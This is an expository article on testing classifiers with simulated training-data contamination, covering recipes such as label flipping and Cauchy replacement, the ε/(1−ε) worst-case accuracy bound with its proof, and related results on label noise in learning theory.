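# Simulated Data Contamination for Testing Classifiers: Label Flipping, Feature Swapping, and Gaussian and Cauchy Replacement

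## What is a contamination test?

A contamination test measures how much accuracy a classifier loses when some of its training data are wrong. Real data sets nearly always contain mistakes, but nobody knows exactly how many or where they are, so researchers add mistakes themselves. They take a data set whose labels they trust, divide it into a training part and a test part, and corrupt a chosen share of the training part. Then they train the classifier on this partly corrupted training data and count its errors on the unaltered test part. The baseline is the error rate of the same method trained on the original training data. If the error rate is 10% after clean training and 12% after training on data with 5% of the labels wrong, the corruption raised the error rate by 2 percentage points.

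Yan, Gong and colleagues (2011) assembled a set of such corruptions to study satellite images in *Classification under Data Contamination with Application to Remote Sensing Image Mis-registration*. Land-use mapping labels each pixel of an image with a type of land, such as corn or rice. If the image is slightly out of position, an error called mis-registration, pixels near the edge of a field get the neighboring field's label. Specialists usually measure this error as a displacement in pixels. Yan and colleagues instead measured the share of pixels that end up wrong, because the same displacement affects a patchwork of small fields much more than a large forest.

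For each data set and type of corruption, they tried rates of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10%. At each rate, they randomly corrupted the training data 100 separate times and averaged the losses, since the damage depends on which observations are corrupted.

### Classifiers and the best possible rule

A classifier is a rule that assigns each observation to one of a fixed set of classes. Each observation has features, the measurements the classifier may use, and a label, the class it belongs to. In the cropland image that Yan and colleagues used, a pixel's features are ten readings of a vegetation index (an optical measure of how green the ground is) taken at different times of the year, and its label is one of five kinds of land use. The class prior, written π, is the share of all observations that belong to a class, whatever their features. If 30% of the pixels are rice, then π for rice is 0.3.

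Features rarely determine the class completely. Two crops can look equally green on all ten dates, and then even a perfect classifier has to guess. The Bayes rule picks the most likely class at every point, so no classifier that uses the same features can have a lower error rate. Yan, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Structured Approach to the Analysis of Remote Sensing Images* that more data or a better algorithm cannot get below this rate. Only better features can lower it.

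Computing the Bayes rule requires the exact distribution of features and labels, which nobody knows for real data, so a learning method has to approximate the rule from a sample. A classifier is consistent if its error approaches that of the Bayes rule as the training set grows, and universally consistent if this happens for every distribution. Yan and colleagues give two examples: the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules into a strong one and has the property if training stops early enough.

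When the training data are contaminated, a consistent method approaches the Bayes rule of the corrupted distribution instead of the clean one. Adding more data with the same proportion of errors brings the classifier closer to that wrong rule, so part of the damage can remain no matter how much data is added. In practice, this damage appears as accuracy loss, which is the rise in error on clean test data, in percentage points, caused by training on contaminated data.

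### The two-bell example

These quantities are easy to calculate in a small artificial problem with two equally common classes and a single feature, x. In the first class, x follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean −1 and variance 1. In the second, x has the same distribution except that its mean is +1.

The height of the second bell divided by the height of the first is e^(2x). At x = 1, the second class is about 7.4 times as likely as the first, so its probability is 88%. At x = 0.1 its probability is only 55%, and at x = 0 the two classes tie. The Bayes rule is therefore to choose the second class when x is above 0 and the first when x is below 0.

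This rule errs on a member of the first class whenever x lands above 0, which is one standard deviation above that class's mean. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than one standard deviation 15.9% of the time. By symmetry the rule also errs on 15.9% of the second class, and since each class makes up half of the data, the overall error is

½ × 15.9% + ½ × 15.9% = 15.9%.

No classifier can do better on this problem. If bad training data move the cut from 0 to 0.1, the error on the first class falls to 13.6%, the error on the second rises to 18.4%, and the average rises by about a tenth of a percentage point to 16.0%. With the cut at 0.5, the two errors are 6.7% and 30.9%, and the average is 2.9 points higher than with the cut at 0. Small displacements add little error because observations between the old cut and the new one are almost equally likely to belong to either class.

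The example also shows why the test part has to stay clean. Suppose the experimenter flipped 5% of the test labels as well. The Bayes rule would then appear to err on 0.95 × 15.9% + 0.05 × 84.1% = 19.3% of the test observations. Its measured error would rise by 3.4 points although the rule had not changed, and the experimenter could no longer tell how much of a classifier's measured error came from poor learning and how much from wrong test labels.

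### The mixture model and where it came from

Yan and colleagues describe contaminated training data with one formula:

G̃ = (1 − ε)G + εH

Here G is the distribution of correct observations, H is the distribution of the corrupted observations that replace them, and G̃ is the distribution of the resulting training data. Each training observation independently comes from H with probability ε, the contamination rate, and otherwise from G. A training set of 1,000 observations at ε = 5% will contain about 50 corrupted ones, give or take 7. Independence is a simplification for satellite images, where the wrong pixels cluster along the edges of fields.

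Mixtures of this kind are much older than machine learning. Simon Newcomb used them for measurement errors in 1886, according to Huber (2002) in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*. Huber credits the statistician John Tukey with recognizing that some standard procedures are extremely sensitive to departures from their assumptions that look negligible. In his 1960 paper on the subject, Tukey took a normal distribution with variance 1 and mixed in a share ε of a second normal with the same mean and three times the standard deviation. According to Kafadar (2003) in *John Tukey and Robustness*, Tukey varied ε from 0 to ½, and he began the work partly to settle a disagreement among colleagues about how far to trust methods that give extreme values a lot of weight.

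The standard deviation and the mean deviation (the average distance from the mean) are both measures of spread. For exactly normal data, the mean deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reports that this ranking reverses once the fraction of contaminated observations, ε, reaches 0.0018, which is fewer than two in a thousand. At ε = 0.1, the ordinary average has an efficiency of only about 70%, lower than the median's.

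Tukey had fixed the shape of the bad data in advance. Peter Huber's theory, which he began to publish in 1964, let H be any distribution, and Frank Hampel then studied how far a slight change in the data can move an estimate. These statisticians focused mostly on estimating quantities such as a mean. For classification, G and H each describe the features and the label together, so a draw from H can have wrong features, a wrong label, or both.

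Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, point out that nobody can estimate ε from the data when H is unspecified. For example, in the extreme case where H equals G, the mixture is G whatever the value of ε. This is a good argument for simulated contamination, because the experimenter knows both ε and H and can plot accuracy loss against a contamination rate that would be unknown in a real-world data set.

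### How common are gross errors?

A contamination test is informative only if its contamination rates resemble real ones. Statisticians use the term "gross error" for an occasional value that is simply wrong, typically because of a misplaced decimal point, a copying mistake, or a measurement of the wrong object. Yan and colleagues chose their rates based on an estimate, which they attribute to a 1974 paper by Hampel, that gross errors affect 0.1% to 10% of data.

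Hampel's surveys from before and after that paper give higher figures. In 1973 Hampel concluded from a handful of reports in different fields that 5% to 10% of wrong values was "the rule rather than the exception". A spot check of medical data in one clinic had found 8% to 12% gross errors, and a study of earthquake recordings had found 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected ones. The usual range for industrial data was from under 1% to 20%, and one set of about 3,000 points with no detectable error was considered rare. In *Robust statistics*, Hampel (2001) put the typical share at 1% to 10% for routine scientific data and said that it can easily exceed 20% in fields such as medicine.

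These numbers are informal, and most describe records written by hand. They still suggest that a contamination rate of 10%, the highest that Yan and colleagues tried, is ordinary for data collected without special care. Tests that go no higher than 10% leave out the most contaminated data sets in use.

### The recipes

Each recipe for corrupting the training data amounts to a choice of H. The table lists the ones that Yan and colleagues used.

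| Recipe | What changes | What stays | Real error it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global label flipping | The labels of observations picked at random from all classes | The features | Mis-registration |
| Class-restricted label flipping | The labels of observations picked at random from one class | The features, and all labels in the other classes | Errors confined to one part of the data, as an unfavourable case |
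| Feature swapping | All the features of the picked observations, which now come from another, randomly chosen observation | The label | Mis-registration |
| Gaussian replacement | All the features of the picked observations, which are now random draws from a normal distribution | The label | Gross errors of moderate size |
| Cauchy replacement | The same, with draws from a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are common | The label | Gross errors that can be very large, such as a shifted decimal point |
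| Gaussian or Cauchy replacement with centres multiplied by 100 | The same, with the centre of the random draws 100 times as far from zero in every feature | The label | Extremely large gross errors |

In the two-bell example, global flipping gives an H that consists of the same two bells with their labels exchanged. Under Gaussian or Cauchy replacement, the new feature value is independent of its label.

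The recipes differ in how easily someone could find the damage by looking. After a flip or a swap, every feature value is still a genuine measurement, and only the pairing of features with labels is wrong. In his 1973 survey, Hampel calls such errors "hidden contamination" and warns that one usually cannot detect them at all. Multiplying the centres by 100, however, puts values around 250 into a feature whose values lie around 2.5, and a simple plot would expose them. An analyst would probably delete such values before training, but a contamination test leaves them in to show what happens if nobody checks the data.

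The rate of class-restricted flipping can be stated as a share of the affected class or of the whole training set. If two classes are equally common and the experimenter flips 10% of the labels in one of them, the contamination rate is 10% of that class but 5% of the training set. Two experiments that both report "10%" may therefore differ by a factor of two in the number of wrong labels. Class-restricted flipping also changes the class priors, because every flip moves an observation out of the chosen class and into another. Yan and colleagues included it as a hard case and regard the other recipes as roughly average cases, in which the errors fall evenly across the data.

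### What contamination does not include

Bad data can also take the form of slight noise on almost every value. Yan and colleagues (2019) call this data perturbation, which usually comes from additive noise and changes a large proportion of the data by a small amount, while data contamination replaces a random subset with data from a different distribution. In the two-bell example, a perturbation that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every training value widens each bell slightly, from variance 1 to 1.01, and leaves the best cut at 0. Contamination at 5% leaves 95 values in 100 unchanged and may put the other five anywhere.

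The 2011 paper acknowledges that the mixture formula does not cover additive noise, but it also counts rounding among the errors that the formula captures. This is hard to reconcile with the later distinction, since rounding slightly alters nearly every value. The paper's cropland experiment contained both kinds of error. The researchers added a small amount of Gaussian noise to every pixel when they built the image, then mis-registered it so that roughly 3% or 4% of the data were contaminated.

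Machine learning researchers also use "data contamination" for an unrelated problem, in which test questions leak into the training data and a model can answer them from memory, making its score too high. A contamination test uses corrupted training data and clean test data, and the score normally goes down.

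## How much accuracy can a given share of bad data cost at worst?

If a share ε of the training data comes from a different source and the training set is large, the error rate on clean data can rise by at most ε/(1 − ε). Yan and colleagues proved this for two classes and any replacement distribution H. The limit is 1.01 percentage points at 1% contamination, 5.26 points at 5%, and 11.1 points at 10%.

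By the theorem, the Bayes rule for the contaminated distribution G̃ has an error of at most R* + ε/(1 − ε) on clean data, where R* is the clean-data error of the Bayes rule for the clean distribution G.

The number follows from counting votes among 1,000 training observations, 50 of which are false. The best rule for these data picks the majority class at each point, so each observation acts as a vote. If the clean observations are unanimous wherever the false ones lie, the 50 false votes can tie with 50 of the 950 correct ones, and the slightest addition to the false votes changes the decision. The rule is then wrong on 50/950 of the clean data, or 5.26%.

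Where the classes overlap, it takes fewer false observations to reverse a decision, but each reversal adds fewer errors. Suppose 55 of 100 clean observations at a given point belong to one class and 45 to the other. Adding ten false observations to the smaller class creates a tie. If the decision then reverses, the number of errors on the clean observations rises by ten, from 45 to 55. However much the classes overlap, each additional error requires one false observation.

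### The proof

Let m(x) be the gap between the probabilities of the two classes at the point x in clean data. Where the classes have probabilities of 88% and 12%, m is 0.76. Picking the less likely class there raises the error from 12% to 88%, again by 0.76. The accuracy loss is therefore the total of m over the region D in which the two Bayes rules disagree, weighted by the density g of the clean features:

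loss = ∫_D m(x) g(x) dx

False data reverse the decision at x only if they outweigh the clean majority. In the contaminated data, the clean observations give the correct class a lead of (1 − ε) g(x) m(x). The false observations do the most damage if they all carry the other label, and even then they contribute only ε h(x), where h is the density of the features under H. Everywhere in D, then,

(1 − ε) g(x) m(x) ≤ ε h(x), or m(x) g(x) ≤ ε/(1 − ε) × h(x).

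Substituting this into the integral gives

loss ≤ ε/(1 − ε) × ∫_D h(x) dx.

The remaining integral is the share of the false data that lies in D. It cannot exceed 1, and this completes the proof.

The proof also shows why contamination can do less damage than the limit allows. False observations have no effect if they carry the label the clean rule would have chosen, or if there are too few of them in a region to change the decision there. Once the decision in a region has changed, adding more false observations there does no further damage. Randomly placed errors include observations of all three kinds.

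### More than two classes

The same limit follows from error rates alone, without densities. Any rule's error on contaminated data is (1 − ε) times its error on clean data plus ε times its error on false data. The contaminated Bayes rule minimizes this sum, so (1 − ε) times the accuracy it loses on clean data, compared with the clean Bayes rule, is at most ε times the accuracy it gains on false data. That gain is at most 100 percentage points, or 1. Hence (1 − ε) × loss ≤ ε, and dividing by 1 − ε gives the theorem.

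This argument holds for any number of classes. Yan and colleagues instead derived a limit for several classes by applying their two-class result repeatedly, which gave a much looser formula. For five equally common classes and a contamination rate of 5%, their formula gives a limit of 13.9 points, although a limit of 5.26 points still holds. Seven of the ten data sets they took from a public repository have more than two classes. On these, the theoretical curve is higher than necessary, so the measured losses look further from the worst case than they are.

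The error-counting argument also works for a restricted family of rules, such as all single cuts on one feature, if the learning method finds the rule in the family with the fewest errors. The baseline is then the best rule in that family. The argument does not apply to the many methods that minimize some other quantity, such as a squared distance.

### Contamination rates that reach the limit

Yan and colleagues state that the loss equals ε/(1 − ε) only under three conditions. Every false label contradicts the clean Bayes rule, the false observations are spread over the whole feature space in proportion to m(x) g(x), and the contamination rate has one particular value:

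ε = (0.5 − R*)/(1 − R*)

Under these conditions the classes tie everywhere. If every tie goes the wrong way, the error rises from R* to 1 − R*. In the two-bell example, where R* is 15.9%, this takes a contamination rate of 40.6% and costs 68.3 points. (The density that the paper prints for the false observations integrates to ½ and needs a factor of 2.)

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose that the feature space consists of two regions, A and B, each with half of the clean data, and that every clean observation belongs to class 1. The lowest possible error is 0, so under the formula, equality would be possible only at ε = ½. Now suppose that ε is one third and that all the false observations are in region A with the label 0. Clean data in region A then makes up one third of the total, the same share as the false data. The paper's definition of the Bayes rule assigns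 ties to class 0, so the rule is wrong throughout region A and loses 50 percentage points of accuracy, which equals the limit of (1/3)/(2/3).

The last step of the published proof wrongly requires the false data to balance the clean majority at every point. This balance is necessary only where there are false data. Elsewhere the decision stays correct and adds nothing to either side of the inequality. Contamination at any rate up to (0.5 − R*)/(1 − R*) can therefore reach the limit.

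In the two-bell example, equality is possible at a contamination rate of 5% if all the false observations carry the label of the first class and lie between 0 and about 0.69, distributed in proportion to the difference between the two bells. They move the cut from 0 to 0.69 and raise the error by the full 5.26 points, from 15.9% to 21.1%. This correction strengthens the theorem, because no smaller limit on the increase in error holds for every H at the rates of 1% to 10% that the experiments used. Such a limit might exist if equality were possible only at a rate of 40.6%.

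### The effect of a limited training set

Since a real classifier only approximates the contaminated Bayes rule, Yan and colleagues split its excess error on clean data into two parts:

error of the trained classifier − R* = (error of the trained classifier − error of the contaminated Bayes rule) + (error of the contaminated Bayes rule − R*)

The theorem limits the difference in the second pair of brackets to ε/(1 − ε). If the method is universally consistent, the difference in the first pair shrinks to zero as the training set grows, because the classifier eventually disagrees with the contaminated Bayes rule on only a tiny share of the contaminated data. The disagreement is also tiny on a clean test set, because clean data make up 1 − ε of the total. At ε = 5%, for example, a region with 0.1% of the contaminated data can hold at most 0.105% of the clean data.

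The published proof assumes that exact ties have probability zero. A proof that counts errors doesn't need this assumption, and it also covers imperfect training. If a classifier's error on the contaminated distribution is δ above the lowest possible, its excess error on clean data is at most (ε + δ)/(1 − ε). When ε is 5% and δ is 1%, this bound is 6.3 percentage points.

Consistency does not guarantee any particular rate of convergence. One of the data sets that Yan and colleagues used has only 210 training observations in seven classes, and at 5% contamination about ten of them are false. They left finite-sample error out of their theoretical curves and noted that small training sets might need an adjustment. Some of this error cancels in a contamination test because the baseline is the same method trained on the same number of clean observations. Not all of it necessarily cancels, so a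 measured loss slightly above ε/(1 − ε) on a small data set would not contradict the theorem.

### Errors that fall mostly on one class

The theorem requires that the uncorrupted observations still follow the clean distribution. They do if the observations to corrupt are chosen at random, regardless of their class or features. If the errors fall mostly on one class, the loss in accuracy can be almost twice as large.

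Suppose the features carry no information and each observation belongs to class 1 with probability 0.55. The clean Bayes rule always picks class 1 and errs 45% of the time. Now relabel slightly more than one in eleven class 1 observations as class 0. This changes just over 5% of all labels (0.55/11 = 0.05) and leaves class 1 with slightly less than half of them. The contaminated Bayes rule always picks class 0 and errs on 55% of clean data. Accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, although ε/(1 − ε) at ε = 5% is only 5.26%.

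Each relabeling here removes a correct class 1 label and adds a false class 0 label, so it narrows the gap by two. If the experimenter instead replaces a random 5% of all observations with class 0 observations, some of the replaced ones already belonged to class 0. Class 1 keeps 52.25% of the labels, and the decision doesn't change. This kind of replacement reverses the decision only if the contamination rate ε exceeds 1/11 of the whole data set, or about 9.1%. At ε = 1/11, ε/(1 − ε) is exactly 10 points.

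One of two ways to extend the limit to uneven errors is to let ε be the highest error rate in any class or part of the data. At least a share 1 − ε of every kind of clean observation then remains, and everything else can be treated as draws from H. In the example, the highest rate is 1/11, in class 1, which gives the correct limit of 10 points. Yan and colleagues mention a similar extension to contamination rates that vary from place to place but never exceed ε.

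The other is to keep ε as a share of the whole training set and use 2ε as the limit. Corrupting a share ε of the data changes the apparent error of any rule by at most ε. It can raise the apparent error of the clean Bayes rule by ε and lower that of a worse rule by ε, so the worse rule can be selected only if its true error is at most 2ε higher than the Bayes rule's.

| Contamination rate (share of the training set) | Highest loss if corruption ignores class and features | Highest loss if corruption may favor some observations |
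|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 points | 2 points |
| 5% | 5.3 points | 10 points |
| 10% | 11.1 points | 20 points |
| 20% | 25 points | 40 points |

Both extensions give valid limits, so the lower one applies. If an image has 4% wrong pixels overall but 30% in one rare crop, the highest local rate gives a limit of 43 points and the doubled overall rate gives 8. For class-restricted flipping, the original theorem holds if ε is a share of the affected class, but not in general if ε is a share of the whole training set.

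### The same limits in learning theory

Computer scientists had found both limits earlier, while studying adversaries who corrupt data on purpose. In the malicious noise model, each training observation has probability ε of being given to an adversary, who may replace it with anything. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that no learning method can guarantee an error below t unless the contamination rate ε is below t/(1 + t). To guarantee an error below 10%, for example, the rate must be below 1/11, or about 9.1%. Equivalently, no method can guarantee an error below ε/(1 − ε) when the contamination rate is ε.

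*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short proof with only two possible feature values, u and v, where v occurs with probability t. Two candidates for the true rule agree on u and disagree on v. The adversary always supplies v with the label that is wrong under the true rule. When ε = (1 − ε)t, the learner sees v equally often with each label, and the training data look the same under both candidates. A learner that picks one label for v is therefore wrong about v under one of the candidates, which adds t to its error rate. With t = ½, this is the example with regions A and B, in which ε was one third.

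Yan and colleagues prove that the contaminated Bayes rule loses at most ε/(1 − ε) in accuracy. Kearns and Li show that no method that commits to one label per point can guarantee a smaller loss, even with unlimited data and computing time. Chen and colleagues use the same quantity in a more general setting, where contamination at rate ε can hide the difference between two clean distributions if no event differs in probability between them by more than ε/(1 − ε).

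Getting close to this limit takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that when the contamination rate is Δ below t/(1 + t), a learner needs at least on the order of t/Δ² + d/Δ observations. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of rules is by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Halving Δ quadruples the first term.

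Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, studied a more powerful adversary, who sees the whole training set and then chooses about a share ε of the observations to replace. They proved that no method can guarantee an error below 2ε under this nasty noise. The example with a probability of 0.55 has the same worst-case loss, 10 points at 5%. Diochnos separates noise, where chance selects the observations, from poisoning, where an attacker does. Nasty noise resembles poisoning in this respect.

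*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to the removal of data. A malicious adversary can, in effect, only add false observations, while a nasty one can also remove correct ones of its choice. For methods that must work with any distribution of features, the paper shows how to turn an error of t under malicious noise into roughly t(1 − ε) + ε under nasty noise. Substituting ε/(1 − ε) for t gives 2ε. The two kinds of noise can differ far more when the method only has to work for one known distribution but must run in reasonable time. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any chosen factor, there are problems where the malicious noise rate that a fast method can tolerate exceeds the tolerable nasty noise rate by that factor.

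A factor of two also appears when the task is to decide which of two known distributions produced a sample. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) compares contamination that only adds observations with contamination that may also remove them. It shows that, up to a constant factor, testing under the second kind at rate ε requires no more data than testing under the first at rate 2ε, and that no smaller multiple of ε is enough in general.

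These limits assume that the classifier always gives the same answer at the same point. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that allowing random answers can halve the limit for malicious noise, to ½ × ε/(1 − ε). In region A of the earlier example, a coin toss is wrong half the time whichever class is correct, so the loss is 25 points instead of 50. For nasty noise, the limit falls from 2ε to 1.5ε, or to ε if the learner knows how the clean features are distributed. If no single feature value is common, Blanc can convert the randomized classifier into a deterministic one with about the same error. An ordinary classifier trained to fit the corrupted labels gets none of this benefit, so ε/(1 − ε) remains the relevant limit for most contamination tests.

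Fast algorithms often have much weaker guarantees. In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) study rules that add up weighted yes-or-no features and compare the sum with a threshold. They give the first algorithm for learning such rules that runs in polynomial time under nasty noise when all combinations of features are equally likely. Its error is bounded by a power of the contamination rate. When only labels are corrupted, they obtain an exponent of 1/25, which they say may be improvable. This guarantee has no practical value at a contamination rate of 5%, because 0.05 to the power of 1/25 is 0.89.

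### The comparison with domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the study of classifiers trained on one distribution and tested on another. The two may differ in any way, for example because the training and test photographs come from different cameras. Yan and colleagues compare their theorem with a 2010 result by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which limits how much higher a rule's error can be on the test distribution than on the training distribution. The limit is the sum of a term that measures how much the features differ between the two distributions, a term that allows for the finite sample, and λ, the smallest combined error that any single rule in the family has on both distributions.

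With unlimited data and a contamination rate of ε, Yan and colleagues reduce this sum to ε + λ, where λ stays above zero when the classes overlap. In the two-bell example, every rule errs on at least 15.9% of the clean data and, at a contamination rate of 5%, on at least 0.95 × 15.9% = 15.1% of the contaminated data. Adding these gives a λ of at least 31%, so the sum is at least 36 points, compared with 5.26. Yan and colleagues found a similar gap for two overlapping Gaussian classes contaminated with Cauchy data, where the domain-adaptation limit quickly approached 50%, even though they favored that older limit by replacing λ with a smaller quantity that was easier to compute.

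The comparison is still somewhat unfair, because the two results limit different things. Ben-David and colleagues compare the errors of one rule on two distributions, while Yan and colleagues compare two rules on clean data. Ben-David and colleagues also measure the difference between the distributions from unlabeled features alone, so their limit needs λ to cover any change in the labels. Their result is useful when the new data has no labels. In a contamination test, the experimenter knows that a share 1 − ε of the training data is correct, and this knowledge makes the much lower limit possible.

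Yan and colleagues also point out that the older result requires a finite VC dimension. This excludes support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, a common way to let the boundary between the classes curve freely. They used these machines in most of their experiments. They say the requirement also excludes the nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the closest training observation. But their own theorem does not cover this rule either, because the rule keeps copying minority labels wherever the classes overlap and so is not universally consistent.

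## What happens when labels are flipped at random across all classes?

Flipping labels at random does far less damage than the worst kind of contamination. With two classes and unlimited data, a consistent classifier loses no accuracy as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, whereas the worst kind of contamination lowers accuracy by 5.26 points at a rate of only 5%. But real training sets are finite and some popular methods are not consistent, and in both cases flipped labels lower accuracy.

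### The recipe and its variants

In global label flipping, a random share ε of the training observations gets a wrong label. If there are more than two classes, the new label can be drawn at random from the wrong ones. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, did this to images of handwritten digits, so a 3 chosen for flipping was equally likely to become any of the other nine digits.

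Other researchers redraw the label from all K classes, including the right one. Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, redraw each label with probability φ and describe φ as the share of noise. But one redrawn label in K comes out right by luck, so the share of wrong labels is only

ε = φ(K − 1)/K.

| Number of classes | Wrong labels after redrawing 10% | Wrong labels after redrawing 50% | Tipping point (share of wrong labels) |
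|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 8% | 40% | 80% |
| 7 | 8.6% | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| 10 | 9% | 45% | 90% |

The last column gives the rate at which the best rule for the flipped data stops being the right one.

Redrawing labels at random is easy to confuse with flipping them. In their two-class experiment, Barreto de Farias and de Castro found a curve symmetric around φ = 50%, which they attributed to labels inverting at high noise levels. Redrawing cannot invert the labels, because half of them are still right at φ = 100%. The explanation fits flipping, which suggests that the experiment did not follow the stated definition.

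Some rates also depend on the class sizes. Le Baher, Lemaire and Trinquart (2020), in *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers*, multiply the nominal rate by the share of the rarer class, so a nominal rate of 50% flips 12.5% of all labels if that class makes up a quarter of the data. In one of their data sets the rarer class makes up only 1.8%, so flipping 10% of all labels would leave about six false members of that class for every true one.

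*Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) lists several sources of wrong labels: coding mistakes in recording the data, cases that even experts find hard, cheap labels from crowdsourcing services, and labels assigned by an imperfect algorithm. Global flipping imitates coding mistakes well, because they can affect any observation. Redrawing imitates a careless annotator who picks one of the K classes without looking at the case. Neither method imitates errors in difficult diagnoses well, because those errors depend on the patient's features.

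### Why the Bayes rule survives

Suppose that class 1 has probability p at some point in the feature space. After flipping, a label there reads 1 either because it was 1 and stayed, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or because it was 0 and flipped, which has probability ε(1 − p). The new probability of class 1 is the sum,

p + ε(1 − 2p),

and its distance from one half is (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). For any ε below ½ the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the probability moves closer to one half but never crosses it. The Bayes rule therefore makes the same choice everywhere.

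Random flips across all classes mostly cancel because they go in both directions. In the earlier example of 55 votes against 45, ten well-placed false labels were enough for a tie. If 10% of the labels in each class are flipped instead, the larger class loses 5.5 votes and gains 4.5, so it still leads by 54 to 46.

With K classes, and flips that spread evenly over the wrong ones, a class with probability p ends up with

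p × (1 − εK/(K − 1)) + ε/(K − 1).

Flipping transforms every class's probability in the same way, so the most likely class stays the most likely as long as the factor in brackets is positive, which is true for any ε below (K − 1)/K, the tipping point in the table. Past that point the order reverses. In the two-bell example, a consistent classifier trained with 60% of the labels flipped would approach an error of 84.1%. In the redraw variant the factor is 1 − φ, so the order stays the same unless every label is random.

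The high tipping points for problems with many classes depend on the wrong labels being spread evenly across the classes. If annotators always mistake rice for corn, even a field that is certainly rice will be labeled corn more often than rice once more than half of its labels are wrong. The argument also requires the same flip rate in every class.

### Where the loss comes from

Flipping multiplies the more likely class's lead in probability by 1 − 2ε but hardly changes the random variation in a sample of labels. A learner therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to identify the more likely class with the same reliability. At x = 0.1 in the two-bell example, the second class has a probability of 55%, and a majority vote among 101 labels drawn at that point is right about 84% of the time. Flipping 30% of the labels lowers the probability to 52%, and the vote is then right only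 66% of the time. Getting back to 84% takes about 631 labels.

The k-nearest-neighbor classifier takes such votes among the k training observations closest to the new one. Its excess error (the amount above the Bayes error) has a variance part, which comes from chance variation in the vote and shrinks as k grows, and a bias part, which comes from using neighbors that are too far away and grows with k. Cannings and colleagues proved that, with at least five features and under some smoothness conditions, uniform flipping multiplies the leading variance term by (1 − 2ε)^−2 and leaves the leading bias term unchanged.

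A larger k partly offsets the effect of the flipped labels. If the experimenter chooses k well for both the clean and the flipped data, the excess error grows by a factor of (1 − 2ε)^(−8/(d+4)), where d is the number of features.

| Share of labels flipped | Increase in the variance term | Increase in excess error with five features and a well-chosen k |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 times | 1.10 times |
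| 10% | 1.56 times | 1.22 times |
| 20% | 2.78 times | 1.57 times |
| 30% | 6.25 times | 2.26 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 4.18 times |

These factors apply only to the excess error. A classifier whose error is 1 percentage point above the Bayes error after clean training would be about 1.22 points above it with 10% of the labels flipped, so it would lose 0.22 points of accuracy. With a large training set, the excess error is already small, so the loss is small too.

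With k = 1, the classifier gives each point the label of its nearest neighbor, even when that label is false. If the classes do not overlap and the training set is large, its accuracy falls by ε, or 5 percentage points when 5% of labels are flipped. Earlier work found that flipped labels hurt nearest-neighbor methods, and Cannings and colleagues attribute this result to small samples and small values of k.

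They also studied support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel. The known guarantee on how fast the error approaches the Bayes error is the same with flipped labels as with clean ones, provided the features lie in a bounded region and the classes satisfy certain conditions near the boundary between them. The guarantee covers only the rate of improvement as data accumulate, so flipped labels can still raise the error at any given sample size. In simulations with two features and 30% of the labels flipped, both methods still appeared to approach the Bayes error.

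### The exception: linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis assumes that each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread. It estimates the class shares, the means and the common variance, and calculates the boundary from them. For one feature, the cut lies at

midpoint between the means + variance × ln(share of the common class / share of the rare class) / distance between the means,

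if the rare class has the higher mean. When the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and the cut is the midpoint. In the two-bell example, flipping pulls the two estimated means toward each other by the same amount, so the cut stays at 0 and a large training set loses nothing.

The cut moves when the classes are unequal in size. Cannings and colleagues give an example in which the common class has 90% of the data and a mean of −1, and the rare class has 10% and a mean of +1. A second feature carries no information. With clean labels, the cut is at 0 + 1 × 2.197/2 = 1.10, and the error is 7.0%, which is the Bayes error.

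Now flip 30% of the labels. The group labeled as rare grows to 34% of the data, and because most of its members really belong to the common class, its mean falls to −0.59. The mean of the other group is −0.91, and the estimated variance rises to 1.34. The cut is then at

−0.75 + 1.34 × 0.663/0.321 = 2.02.

The error rises to 8.6%, an accuracy loss of 1.6 points, and more data cannot reduce it. The rare class is affected most, with the classifier recognizing only 15.5% of its members instead of 46.1%. The best cutoff for the flipped data is still 1.10, but the method doesn't find it because each labeled group is now a mixture of two bell curves and no longer has the shape the method assumes.

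For each flip rate and each pair of unequal class shares, the errors in the formula cancel at exactly one distance between the means. At any other distance, the method is inconsistent. But the damage is slight at the flip rates that contamination tests usually cover. The same calculation gives a loss of 0.06 points at 5% and 0.3 points at 10%.

### Boosting with convex losses

AdaBoost and other boosting methods predict the class from the sign of a weighted sum of simple rules. They choose the weights to minimize an average penalty, which depends on the margin z. The margin is the size of the weighted sum, counted as positive if the prediction matches the observation's label and negative if it doesn't. AdaBoost's penalty is e^(−z), and a variant called LogitBoost uses ln(1 + e^(−z)). Both are convex, so the penalty for a mistake grows without limit as the prediction becomes more confident.

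Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2010 that every penalty of this type can fail at every flip rate between 0 and ½. For each penalty and flip rate, they constructed a data set that some weighted sum classifies perfectly, but where minimizing the penalty after flipping does no better than guessing (recounted in *The perils of being unhinged*, 2021).

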